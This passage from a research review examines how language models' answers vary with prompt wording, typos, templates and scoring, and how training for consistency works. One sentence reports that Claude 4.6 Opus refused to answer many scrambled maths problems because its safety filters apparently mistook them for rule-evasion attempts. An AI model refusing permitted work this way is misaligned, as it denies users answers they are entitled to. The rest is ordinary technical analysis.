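If two wordings are identical up to the end of the subject's name, the first step gives the same result for both, because later words do not affect a token's hidden state. For example, "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie is originally from" have the same hidden state at "Curie" when the same prompt precedes them. Any difference in the answers must then arise in the second or third step.

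Better recall could still help by giving the right answer a larger lead. Suppose the attributes at "Curie" put the right city 1 point ahead of its closest rival in one model and 3 points ahead in another, and that the wording can shift this lead by up to 2 points either way:

| | Lead from the attributes | Lead after the wording has its effect | Can the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker recall | 1 | −1 to 3 | Yes |
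| Stronger recall | 3 | 1 to 5 | No |

However, the attribute rate does not measure this lead. It counts any token from the Wikipedia snippets, and snippets about Marie Curie mention both Warsaw, where she was born, and Paris, where she worked. If tuning strengthened the model's association between Curie and both cities equally, the attribute rate would rise but the lead would not. A more direct test would measure how far the right answer is ahead of the model's most common wrong one.

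### How strong is the evidence?

The claim that better recall explains the difference between LLaMA and its tuned versions rests on a single base model. LLaMA has the lowest attribute rate, but it also differs from all ten tuned models in other ways, including its prompts. The tuned models' prompts use a chat layout that begins before the subject, so it can affect the subject's hidden state. Anything else the tuned models share could explain the results equally well. The paper reports these internal measurements only for the LLaMA family. Falcon-7B-Instruct would have been a useful test because its agreement on ParaRel fell after tuning.

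The extraction results have a different weakness, which is the number of tests behind them. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so testing attention and the MLPs in every layer gives 64 correlations. About three of these would be significant by chance even if extraction were unrelated to agreement. Fierro and colleagues found 13, but neighbouring layers probably give similar results, so the tests are probably not independent. With a strict correction for 64 tests, three correlations remain significant: attention in layer 19 and the MLPs in layers 19 and 20.

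With only ten models, even the estimates of the strong correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 0.71 to 0.98 for attention in layer 19, and 0.04 to 0.91 for layer 21. Reporting only significant layers also exaggerates the typical strength of the link, because with so few models only strong correlations are significant.

The correlation could also come from a third factor, a model's tendency to give the same popular answer whatever the question. An extraction counts even if the answer is wrong, so such a model might have both high extraction and high agreement.

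The attribute rate peaked at about 30%. Fierro and colleagues compare this with a peak of 40% in the earlier work, but Geva and colleagues describe their own peak as close to 50%. Fierro and colleagues did not have the original data, and suggest that the gap comes from using different Wikipedia snippets and sentence templates. Their attribute lists averaged 1,936 tokens per subject, compared with about 1,100 in the original, so shorter lists do not explain the lower peak. The difference matters little for comparing LLaMA with its tuned versions, because all were tested with the same lists, but it suggests that the measure depends on details of the method.

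Most importantly, Fierro and colleagues did not intervene in the models. Geva and colleagues showed that disabling a step changes the answer, but nobody has shown that strengthening the first step in LLaMA would raise its agreement across wordings. Researchers could test this by copying the subject's hidden state from a tuned model into LLaMA and checking whether LLaMA's answers then vary less.

### Does tuning change where a model stores facts?

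In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied hidden states between base and tuned models, though not to study consistency. They gave base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B four worked examples, then asked whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" were true.

They then replaced the hidden states in the false statement, one at a time, with the corresponding ones from the true statement, and measured how far each replacement shifted the answer towards "true". Replacements at the subject, the object and the last token had the largest effects. Maps of these locations were nearly the same before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.98 or higher for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because the researchers set the lower half of the range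 of effects to zero before comparing the maps.

Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. This is compatible with better recall of attributes but doesn't show that the new representations contain more attributes. They might contain the same facts in a form that projects more clearly onto the vocabulary, which would also raise the attribute rate. Geva and colleagues warn that the projection only approximates what a hidden state contains.

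### Familiarity with prompts

Tuned models may be more consistent because they were trained on many prompts that resemble the test prompts. Qin and colleagues suggest that training on instructions and responses teaches a model what the parts of a prompt template are for, so it can focus on the question. In their tests, tuning mainly made interactions between small numbers of words more stable. Including a worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first example helped more than later ones.

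If familiarity were the whole explanation, a base model given a worked example should be about as consistent as a tuned model. The POSIX results for Llama-2 on MMLU partly support this, since a worked example closed the gap between the two models for paraphrases but not for changes of format.

Familiarity could help with the second step of recall by making it clearer which relation the prompt asks for. The best evidence that this step matters comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which identifies attention heads whose output, projected onto the vocabulary, gives words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 produces "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt that only gives examples, "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The same head produces "companies"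 for "The company that produces Mini E is".

On average, 73% of these task heads were the same whether a prompt described the task or gave examples. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and did so more strongly, than prompts that failed. When examples were added, accuracy rose with either the number of active heads or the strength of their output in 14 of 17 tasks.

Yang and colleagues also took prompts that had failed and replaced the output of the task heads with an amplified average from successful prompts. Some of the answers became correct. As they increased the amplification, more of the heads that retrieve facts produced the right answer. A weak signal about the task can therefore cause a failure that appears only at extraction.

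A prompt can also activate the wrong task. After the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of its maker, "Dodge". The second example fits two relations, a product's maker and its country. Ambiguous examples like this tended to activate the heads for the intended task less and the heads for the competing task more.

This evidence is stronger than a correlation, but the heads explain only part of the variation. Activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Even when amplifying a signal corrects the answer, a weak signal may not have caused the original failure. The main experiments used one tuned model, so they don't show whether tuning strengthens these heads.

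However, the work gives a reason to be cautious about the finding that tuning leaves the relation step unchanged. The cosine gap compares whole hidden states, so it could easily miss a change in a few heads. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model reliably retrieves a fact only if the prompts that teach the fact and the prompts that ask for it converge on a shared internal representation during training.

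### Does tuning mainly change style?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) argues that tuning mostly teaches a model an assistant's style, while its knowledge comes from the base model. The researchers had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests. At each position in a reply, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

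The base model ranked the tuned model's token first in 77.7% of positions, and among its top three in 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unchanged. In a reply about a dog breed, the base model could produce the answer, "Chihuahua", after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

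These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was always given the tuned model's text to continue. A different word early in a reply can change everything after it, and the models differed most near the start. Still, prompting alone produced much of the same effect as tuning. With three carefully styled examples and a general instruction, the base Mistral-7B matched or surpassed Mistral-7B-Instruct in the researchers' evaluation.

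A change of style alone cannot explain higher agreement on ParaRel, because the models choose from a fixed list of answers, so a polite opening makes no difference. If tuning changed only style, the gains would have to come from something else, such as the different prompts given to base and tuned models.

The results of Lin and colleagues also don't rule out the explanation based on recall. Their study compared the ranks of tokens, so it would not detect a rise in an answer's probability from 51% to 95%, because the answer ranks first in both cases. But the much larger lead would make the answer less likely to change when the wording does.

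### Where do two wordings diverge?

For the layer-by-layer comparison in *Hallucination-R1*, the researchers projected the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B onto the vocabulary at every layer, for both the original question and the paraphrase that led to a wrong answer. They then calculated

$$\Delta^{\ell}=\log p^{\ell}(\text{right answer})-\log p^{\ell}(\text{wrong answer})$$

using the first token of each answer. A positive value means that the model favours the right answer at that layer.

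They show three cases. In two, the model answered "film" and "English" to paraphrases of a question whose answer is "Greek". In the third, it answered "unknown" when the right answer was "Spanish". In all three, the values of $\Delta^{\ell}$ for the original and the paraphrase were similar in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones.

This may point to the third step, since extraction happens in the upper layers. However, an earlier failure would also become visible only there, because the last token contains little information about the answer until extraction begins. If a paraphrase produced a weak signal about the relation, the early values of $\Delta^{\ell}$ could look normal and the late layers would extract the wrong attribute. The projection is also least reliable in early layers, where it may miss real differences.

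The wrong answers suggest that more than one step can fail. "English" is the same kind of answer as "Greek", so the model may have identified the relation and then extracted the wrong attribute. "Film" is a different kind of answer, which suggests that the signal about the relation was already wrong before the extraction step.

The researchers present these cases as diagnostic evidence, not as proof of a cause. They did not compare base and tuned models, so the cases do not show which step instruction tuning improves.

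## How inconsistent are current models, and how much of it comes from the scoring?

Many of the comparisons between base and tuned models used small models from 2023 and 2024. More recent studies include GPT-5, Claude Opus and other newer models, nearly all of them instruction-tuned. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of these models, so the studies can measure how much inconsistency remains after tuning but not how much tuning removed. Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured inconsistency is real, because rigid scoring can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

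None of the studies below tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The newest models they covered include Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, which Bellibatlu and colleagues tested as judges of other texts.

### Surface changes and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They altered the prompts in four ways:

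- Word-level changes include typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces and the deletion of common short words.
- Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

For each group, the table shows the largest drop in accuracy that any single change caused on each test, averaged over the six tests. Drops are in percentage points.

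| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
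| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Word-level changes lower Claude Opus 4.5's score nearly as much as they lower the scores of the open models with 70 billion parameters. But its average drop is the smallest of the eight models, and padding lowers the scores of both commercial models by less than 2 points. The results therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that commercial models are as sensitive as open ones.

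Paraphrasing the questions lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, dropped 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may look harmless because GPT-4o's paraphrases standardise the language, which makes some questions easier.

These figures describe the worst case. With the three most damaging word-level changes, Claude's accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, and by 2.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning first. Each result comes from a single run, so the worst of several is also partly bad luck. But the same worst-case calculation shows a drop of only 0.4 points for Claude on paraphrases, so luck probably explains little of the 6.5-point drop for word-level changes.

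Romanou and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between right and wrong answers came from changes in form, much as Srikanth and colleagues did for wording. The share was roughly half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

On MMLU and GPQA, sensitivity to form accounted for more than half of the variation. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models now have similar knowledge of the material. Guessing is another possible reason, at least for GPQA. If a model guesses afresh each time it sees a question, all of the resulting variation counts as sensitivity to form.

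### Typing errors, with and without reasoning

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that reasoning before answering did not lead GPT-5.4 to notice and correct typing errors, contrary to what one might expect. They put errors into 10% of the words in four tests of reading, common sense and mathematics by replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

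| Model | No errors | Wrong key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it when the input contained wrong-key typos. Filler words such as "um" barely lowered the open models' scores. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original text, 84.0% with filler and 56.9% with swapped characters.

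Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between misspellings and filler words to how each changes the tokens. A misspelt word usually splits into unfamiliar tokens, while a filler word adds familiar ones and leaves the rest unchanged. Across 4,160 examples, the amount of splitting was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

Their controlled experiment is less convincing. Swapping characters reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 69.4% to 68.2%, whereas in the main results it fell from 69.8% to 42.0% with the same model, test and error rate.

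Some of the losses may come from the scoring rather than from inconsistency. Zhu and colleagues report that errors in numbers account for most of the failures on GSM8K. If swapping two digits turns 16 eggs into 61 eggs, the problem has a different answer, and a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. This could also help explain why spell-checking did not reliably restore accuracy, since a spell-checker would not flag 61.

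### Scrambled mathematics problems

GPT-5.4 did much better on changes that look far more severe. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For example, they reversed the letters in every word, mixed two problems together word by word, or wrote the text in a zigzag on a grid. In nearly every case, they explained the transformation in the prompt and told the model to undo it before solving the problem.

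Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for the open reasoning models (47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B). Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

Few of these transformations resemble anything a user would type, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can decode text and then solve the problem. Some models managed one decoding task but failed a similar one. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the zigzag ran along the rows and 65% when it ran down the columns. The limit on response length may also have lowered scores, because responses that reached it counted as failures.

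The benchmark barely tests ordinary rewording. The closest test is probably the insertion of "not not" before numbers and adjectives, a kind of substitution that all the models handled relatively well. The contrast with typing errors is still informative, because reversing the letters of a word loses no information and the prompt includes instructions for restoring it, while a typing error can destroy information without any notice in the prompt.

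### Steady accuracy, changing results

Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy can stay nearly the same when questions are paraphrased, even though many individual answers change. The table gives the percentage of questions in their study on which a model got more than one result, such as right and wrong, across different wordings. This is a stricter test than comparing the original result with the most common one, because a single differing result is enough to count a question as inconsistent.

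| Model | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.0 | 25.3 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.5 | 25.8 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.2 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 27.1 |

GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the original GSM8K questions correctly, but its result depended on the wording for 15% of them. Qwen3-0.6B had the fewest conflicts on SimpleQA only because it almost never got those questions right.

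In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent across paraphrases on average, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. In GPT-5.4, reasoning made typing errors more harmful. The two results do not contradict each other, because they involve different models and different changes to the wording.

Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that answers a question correctly under one wording has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it under others. To improve retrieval, they had models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers usually rose even more. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often. Much of the gain in correct answers may therefore come from extra guessing.

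### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the problem?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer.

They scored the answers in two ways. The first was the conventional method for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the probabilities of the options. For open-ended questions, it extracted the answer and compared it with the correct one. In the second, the model wrote freely and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

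For Gemma-2-9B on the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, accuracy with conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper reports that accuracy still varied by 17 points with the judge, but 12 values with a standard deviation of 0.5 cannot be more than about 2.5 points apart, so the true figure is probably 1.7.

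An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing, which suggests that the conventional score sometimes did not reflect the model's answer at all. If a template leads a model to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", every option letter has a tiny probability as the first token, and comparing those probabilities is a poor way to tell which option the model would go on to choose.

Hua and colleagues also measured whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

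| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations for the first three benchmarks cover the same four open models under both scoring methods. On GPQA, the ranking remained unstable even with the judge. On MATH, conventional scoring did as well as the judge because the program recognised equivalent expressions. A fixed rule can therefore work if it accepts every form of the right answer.

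For multiple-choice questions, the comparison changes both how the model answers and how the answer is scored. The model writes a response instead of having its option probabilities compared, and a judge rather than a program reads that response, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. Free generation does not always look steadier. Choi compared scoring methods after task training and found that it looked less steady.

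The objection matters when comparing base and tuned models. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in the expected form, so a rigid scoring program will extract its answers more reliably. Measured sensitivity could fall even if the answers depended on the wording as much as before. Hua and colleagues tested no base models, so their study does not show how large this effect is.

### What remains when scoring is flexible

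Across all six benchmarks, Hua and colleagues found that the result changed with the template for 27% of the questions, even though people had graded the answers. They still read the other 73%, which had the same result under every template, as evidence that templates hardly matter.

Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only about half a point across templates, yet its result changed on 7 of the 50 questions (14%) in the human check. With so few questions, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. Rigid scoring seems to explain most of the swings in accuracy in this study, but not why results on individual questions still change.

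Faghih and colleagues also accepted equivalent answers, and both groups tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA and on problems from MATH:

| Test | Result changed with the template (Hua and colleagues) | Result changed with the question's wording (Faghih and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 18.0% |
| MATH | 32% | 7.5% |

The two groups used different numbers of questions and wordings, so small differences mean little. On MATH, however, the template seems to have mattered much more than the wording of the problem. A template can change how much working a model writes before its answer, which may matter more for solving a mathematics problem than for recalling a fact.

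### Are judge models consistent?

If a judge model replaces a rigid scoring program, the judge's own sensitivity to wording becomes part of the measurement. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point in direct reply to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges 880 human-labelled items from existing datasets. Depending on the item, the judge decided whether a statement was true, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, or chose the better of two responses.

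The table shows how many more points of agreement each judge lost when the instruction changed than when the same prompt ran twice.

| Judge | Truth | Coherence | Relevance | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 3.0 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 3.6 | too few items |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.2 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 13.1 |
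| Llama 3 8B | 11.4 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| **Average of all judges with usable results** | **5.7** | **18.1** | **3.4** | **4.5** |

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided that a drop of less than 2 points would not matter in practice. Models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses, so their results are not independent evidence. After accounting for this, only the drops on the truth and coherence tasks were reliably above 2 points.

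The coherence result partly reflects the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

These results do not overturn Hua and colleagues' findings. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it, which is easier than rating coherence. They also kept the judge's instructions fixed within each benchmark, and its decisions closely matched human decisions.

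Even so, the choice of judge affected one of their sensitivity scores. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The two judges gave similar values for the other six models.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied a harder judgement, choosing between two good responses to the same task. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini both judged 29 pairs of responses, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The two responses appeared in random order, which probably caused some of the reversals.

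Replacing the instruction with an equivalent one changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases (25%), a small sample. When a judge is close to evenly split, the most common verdict can also change by chance. Without a measure of how often that happens, we can't attribute all five changes to the wording.

### How much would the answers differ anyway?

A fair test therefore needs a baseline for sampling noise, such as the repeated prompts that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. This baseline is needed even when the software is set to always choose the most probable token. Yagubyan found that this setting made the judges more repeatable but did not stop the reversals, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model.

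Let $p_k$ be the probability of answer $k$ under one wording and $q_k$ its probability under the other. Two runs with the first wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_kq_k$. The agreement lost to rewording is the average agreement within each wording minus the agreement between them:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\right)-\sum_k p_kq_k=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

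With two possible answers, the loss of agreement is the square of the change in probability. A change of 20 percentage points lowers agreement by only 4 points, while a complete reversal lowers it by 100. The average loss of 5.7 points on the truth task could therefore mean that rewording completely reversed 5.7% of the verdicts, or that it shifted every probability by about 24 percentage points.

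The baseline also depends on how people run the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on coherence both directly and through agent software that handles items in batches:

| | Agreement on the identical prompt | Agreement across wordings | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Through agent software | 68.4% | 56.0% | 12.4 points |

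Haiku was less consistent in every way through the agent software, and the smaller loss from rewording only reflects the lower baseline.

### Open-ended responses

Two open-ended responses rarely match word for word, so researchers often compare their vectors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report that across 42 models the average similarity was 0.821 among responses to one prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases of it. The shortfall from 1 was therefore 0.179 without any rewording and 0.219 with it, a difference of 0.040. A reader who saw only the second similarity figure might attribute the whole 0.219 to rewording.

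That difference is hard to interpret because the similarity scale does not directly measure meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Paraphrasing the prompt could therefore change the main idea of a response and barely lower its similarity score.

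The same weakness affects the choice of paraphrases. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may have very similar vectors. When they tested 16 open models on medical questions, they checked entailment in both directions, as Faghih and colleagues did. A judge model then screened the remaining rewordings, and a clinician audited them. Training on medical text made some models more consistent and others less so.

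Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both instructions in each pair allow the same answers and that neither reverses the meaning of yes and no. They did not have independent raters confirm that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so small differences in meaning could account for some of the losses they measured.

### Why the baseline matters for base and tuned models

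Suppose a base model splits its probability fairly evenly between two answers, while its tuned version puts most of its probability on one. The table gives made-up probabilities for the first answer under two wordings, and shows how often the two wordings would produce the same answer if software drew each answer at random from those probabilities.

| Model | Probability under each wording | Agreement on the identical prompt | Agreement across wordings | Loss from rewording |
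|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unaffected by wording | 60% and 60% | 52% | 52% | 0 points |
| Tuned, unaffected by wording | 95% and 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 points |
| Base, changes its preferred answer | 60% and 40% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Tuned, changes its preferred answer | 95% and 5% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81 points |

In the first two rows, the wording has no effect on either model, but agreement across wordings is much higher after tuning. Without the baseline, this increase would look like a large gain in consistency.

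In the last two rows, the most probable answer changes for both models, but the loss is about 20 times as large for the tuned model. This measure can therefore penalise a sharper distribution, as POSIX does when answers change often. Comparing the most probable answers as well would show that they changed equally often for the two models.

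## Does training for one kind of consistency improve the others?

The evidence so far suggests that training for one kind of consistency mostly doesn't improve the others. In a 2026 comparison, one training method raised the cosine gap about threefold in one model and more than sevenfold in another, but the models' answers varied with the wording as much as before. Unlike ordinary instruction tuning, the methods below aim at consistency directly, by changing the loss, the training data or the way the software combines updates.

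### Training on vectors, probabilities or wordings

Contrastive training works on the vectors. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, introduced a version named CoIN. For each training example they took the last token's hidden state $h$, the hidden state $h^+$ for the same example with a reworded instruction, and the hidden states $h_j^-$ for examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer. They added this term to the usual loss:

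$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

CoIN sets $\tau$ to 0.05, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. If the paraphrase and a single non-paraphrase both have a similarity of 0.9 to the original, the loss is 0.69. If the non-paraphrase's similarity is 0.8 instead, the loss falls to 0.13. With one non-paraphrase, the loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so CoIN in effect trains a model to have a large cosine gap.

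Yan and colleagues applied CoIN to Alpaca and compared it with the same training without the contrastive term. The contrastive term raised accuracy by 1.5 points on paraphrased instructions and by 4.4 points on instructions with single words replaced. It reduced the standard deviation across instructions from 11.0 to 5.9 points for recognising paraphrases and from 9.2 to 3.9 for judging grammar, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 for judging entailment. The tests used new instructions for tasks the model had already seen.

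Consistency regularisation works on the output probabilities. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, trained LLaMA-7B to interpret requests to a voice assistant. Their method, PPCL, minimises

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{original}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{reworded}}+\lambda_3\,\text{JS}(p,q)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses for giving the right response to each version of a request. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions $p$ and $q$ for the two versions:

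$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{m_k},\qquad m_k=\frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

Rewording a request made the model worse at identifying what the user wanted. The table shows how much of that loss each part of the method recovered.

| Change to the request | Divergence term only | Right answers to reworded requests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 13% | 60% | 73% |
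| Paraphrases | 9% | 31% | 57% |

Penalising disagreement did little unless the model also saw the right answers to the reworded requests. Training without the penalty recovered the same 57% for paraphrases when the model had about 50,000 extra rewordings instead of 6,000.

Data methods keep the ordinary loss and vary the wording. In *PAFT* (2025), researchers built a set $T$ of prompt wordings and drew from it at random during fine-tuning. In the notation used earlier for instruction tuning, the objective is

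$$\max_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid t(x))\right]$$

where $t(x)$ is the input $x$ in wording $t$.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, first trained a model on reworded instructions. They then used a form of preference training to teach it to distinguish better from worse among similar responses, with rewards from the model itself instead of human ratings. Others have made smaller changes. For example, Chatterjee and colleagues tried lowering the weights on response tokens.

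### A comparison on four models

These studies used different models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, tested all three approaches under the same conditions. Sadrieh trained the base models Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which covered kinds of task absent from the training data. People wrote the wordings, with 5 to 15 for each test dataset.

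The models wrote their answers freely, and the score $s$ measured how far each answer overlapped with the correct one. For an example with $k$ wordings, the variance is

$$v=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_l-\bar{s})^2$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. If a model is completely right under half the wordings and completely wrong under the rest, $v$ is 0.25, the maximum. Sadrieh averaged $v$ over the examples that the model solved under at least one wording.

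Sadrieh also asked whether some wordings are simply better than others. If so, the same wording should be best for every example. The thesis measures departures from this with

$$1-\frac{\text{best minus worst wording, by average score}}{\text{average over examples of best minus worst score}}$$

Suppose there are two questions, and wording A works only for the first and wording B only for the second. Both wordings average 50%, so the numerator is 0 and the result is 100%. Across the models and datasets, the result averaged 54%, so more than half of the variability came from the pairing of a wording with an example. It was 15% for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sentence's ending, and over 70% for WiC. Searching for one good prompt cannot remove this part of the variability. Some of it may come from questions on which a model is nearly undecided, where any small change can change the answer.

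### When wordings pull a model in different directions

A gradient indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples. The gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B and about 64% in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, reduced their magnitude by about a fifth.

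Even fairly similar gradients can conflict on many parameters, so this conflict is less striking than it sounds. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. If their entries were normally distributed, five wordings with a similarity of 0.5 would conflict on two thirds of the parameters. Averaging five equally long gradients with that similarity would produce a gradient about 23% shorter than each of them. This shortening may not matter, because averaging cancels the part on which the wordings disagree.

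Sadrieh adapted two methods for merging the gradients from different wordings. Prompt-TIES sets the smallest 20% of each gradient's entries to zero. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative values have the larger total magnitude, and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 for a parameter, the ordinary average is 0.2, but Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and uses 0.45. Prompt-DARE drops 20% of the entries at random instead of the smallest ones.

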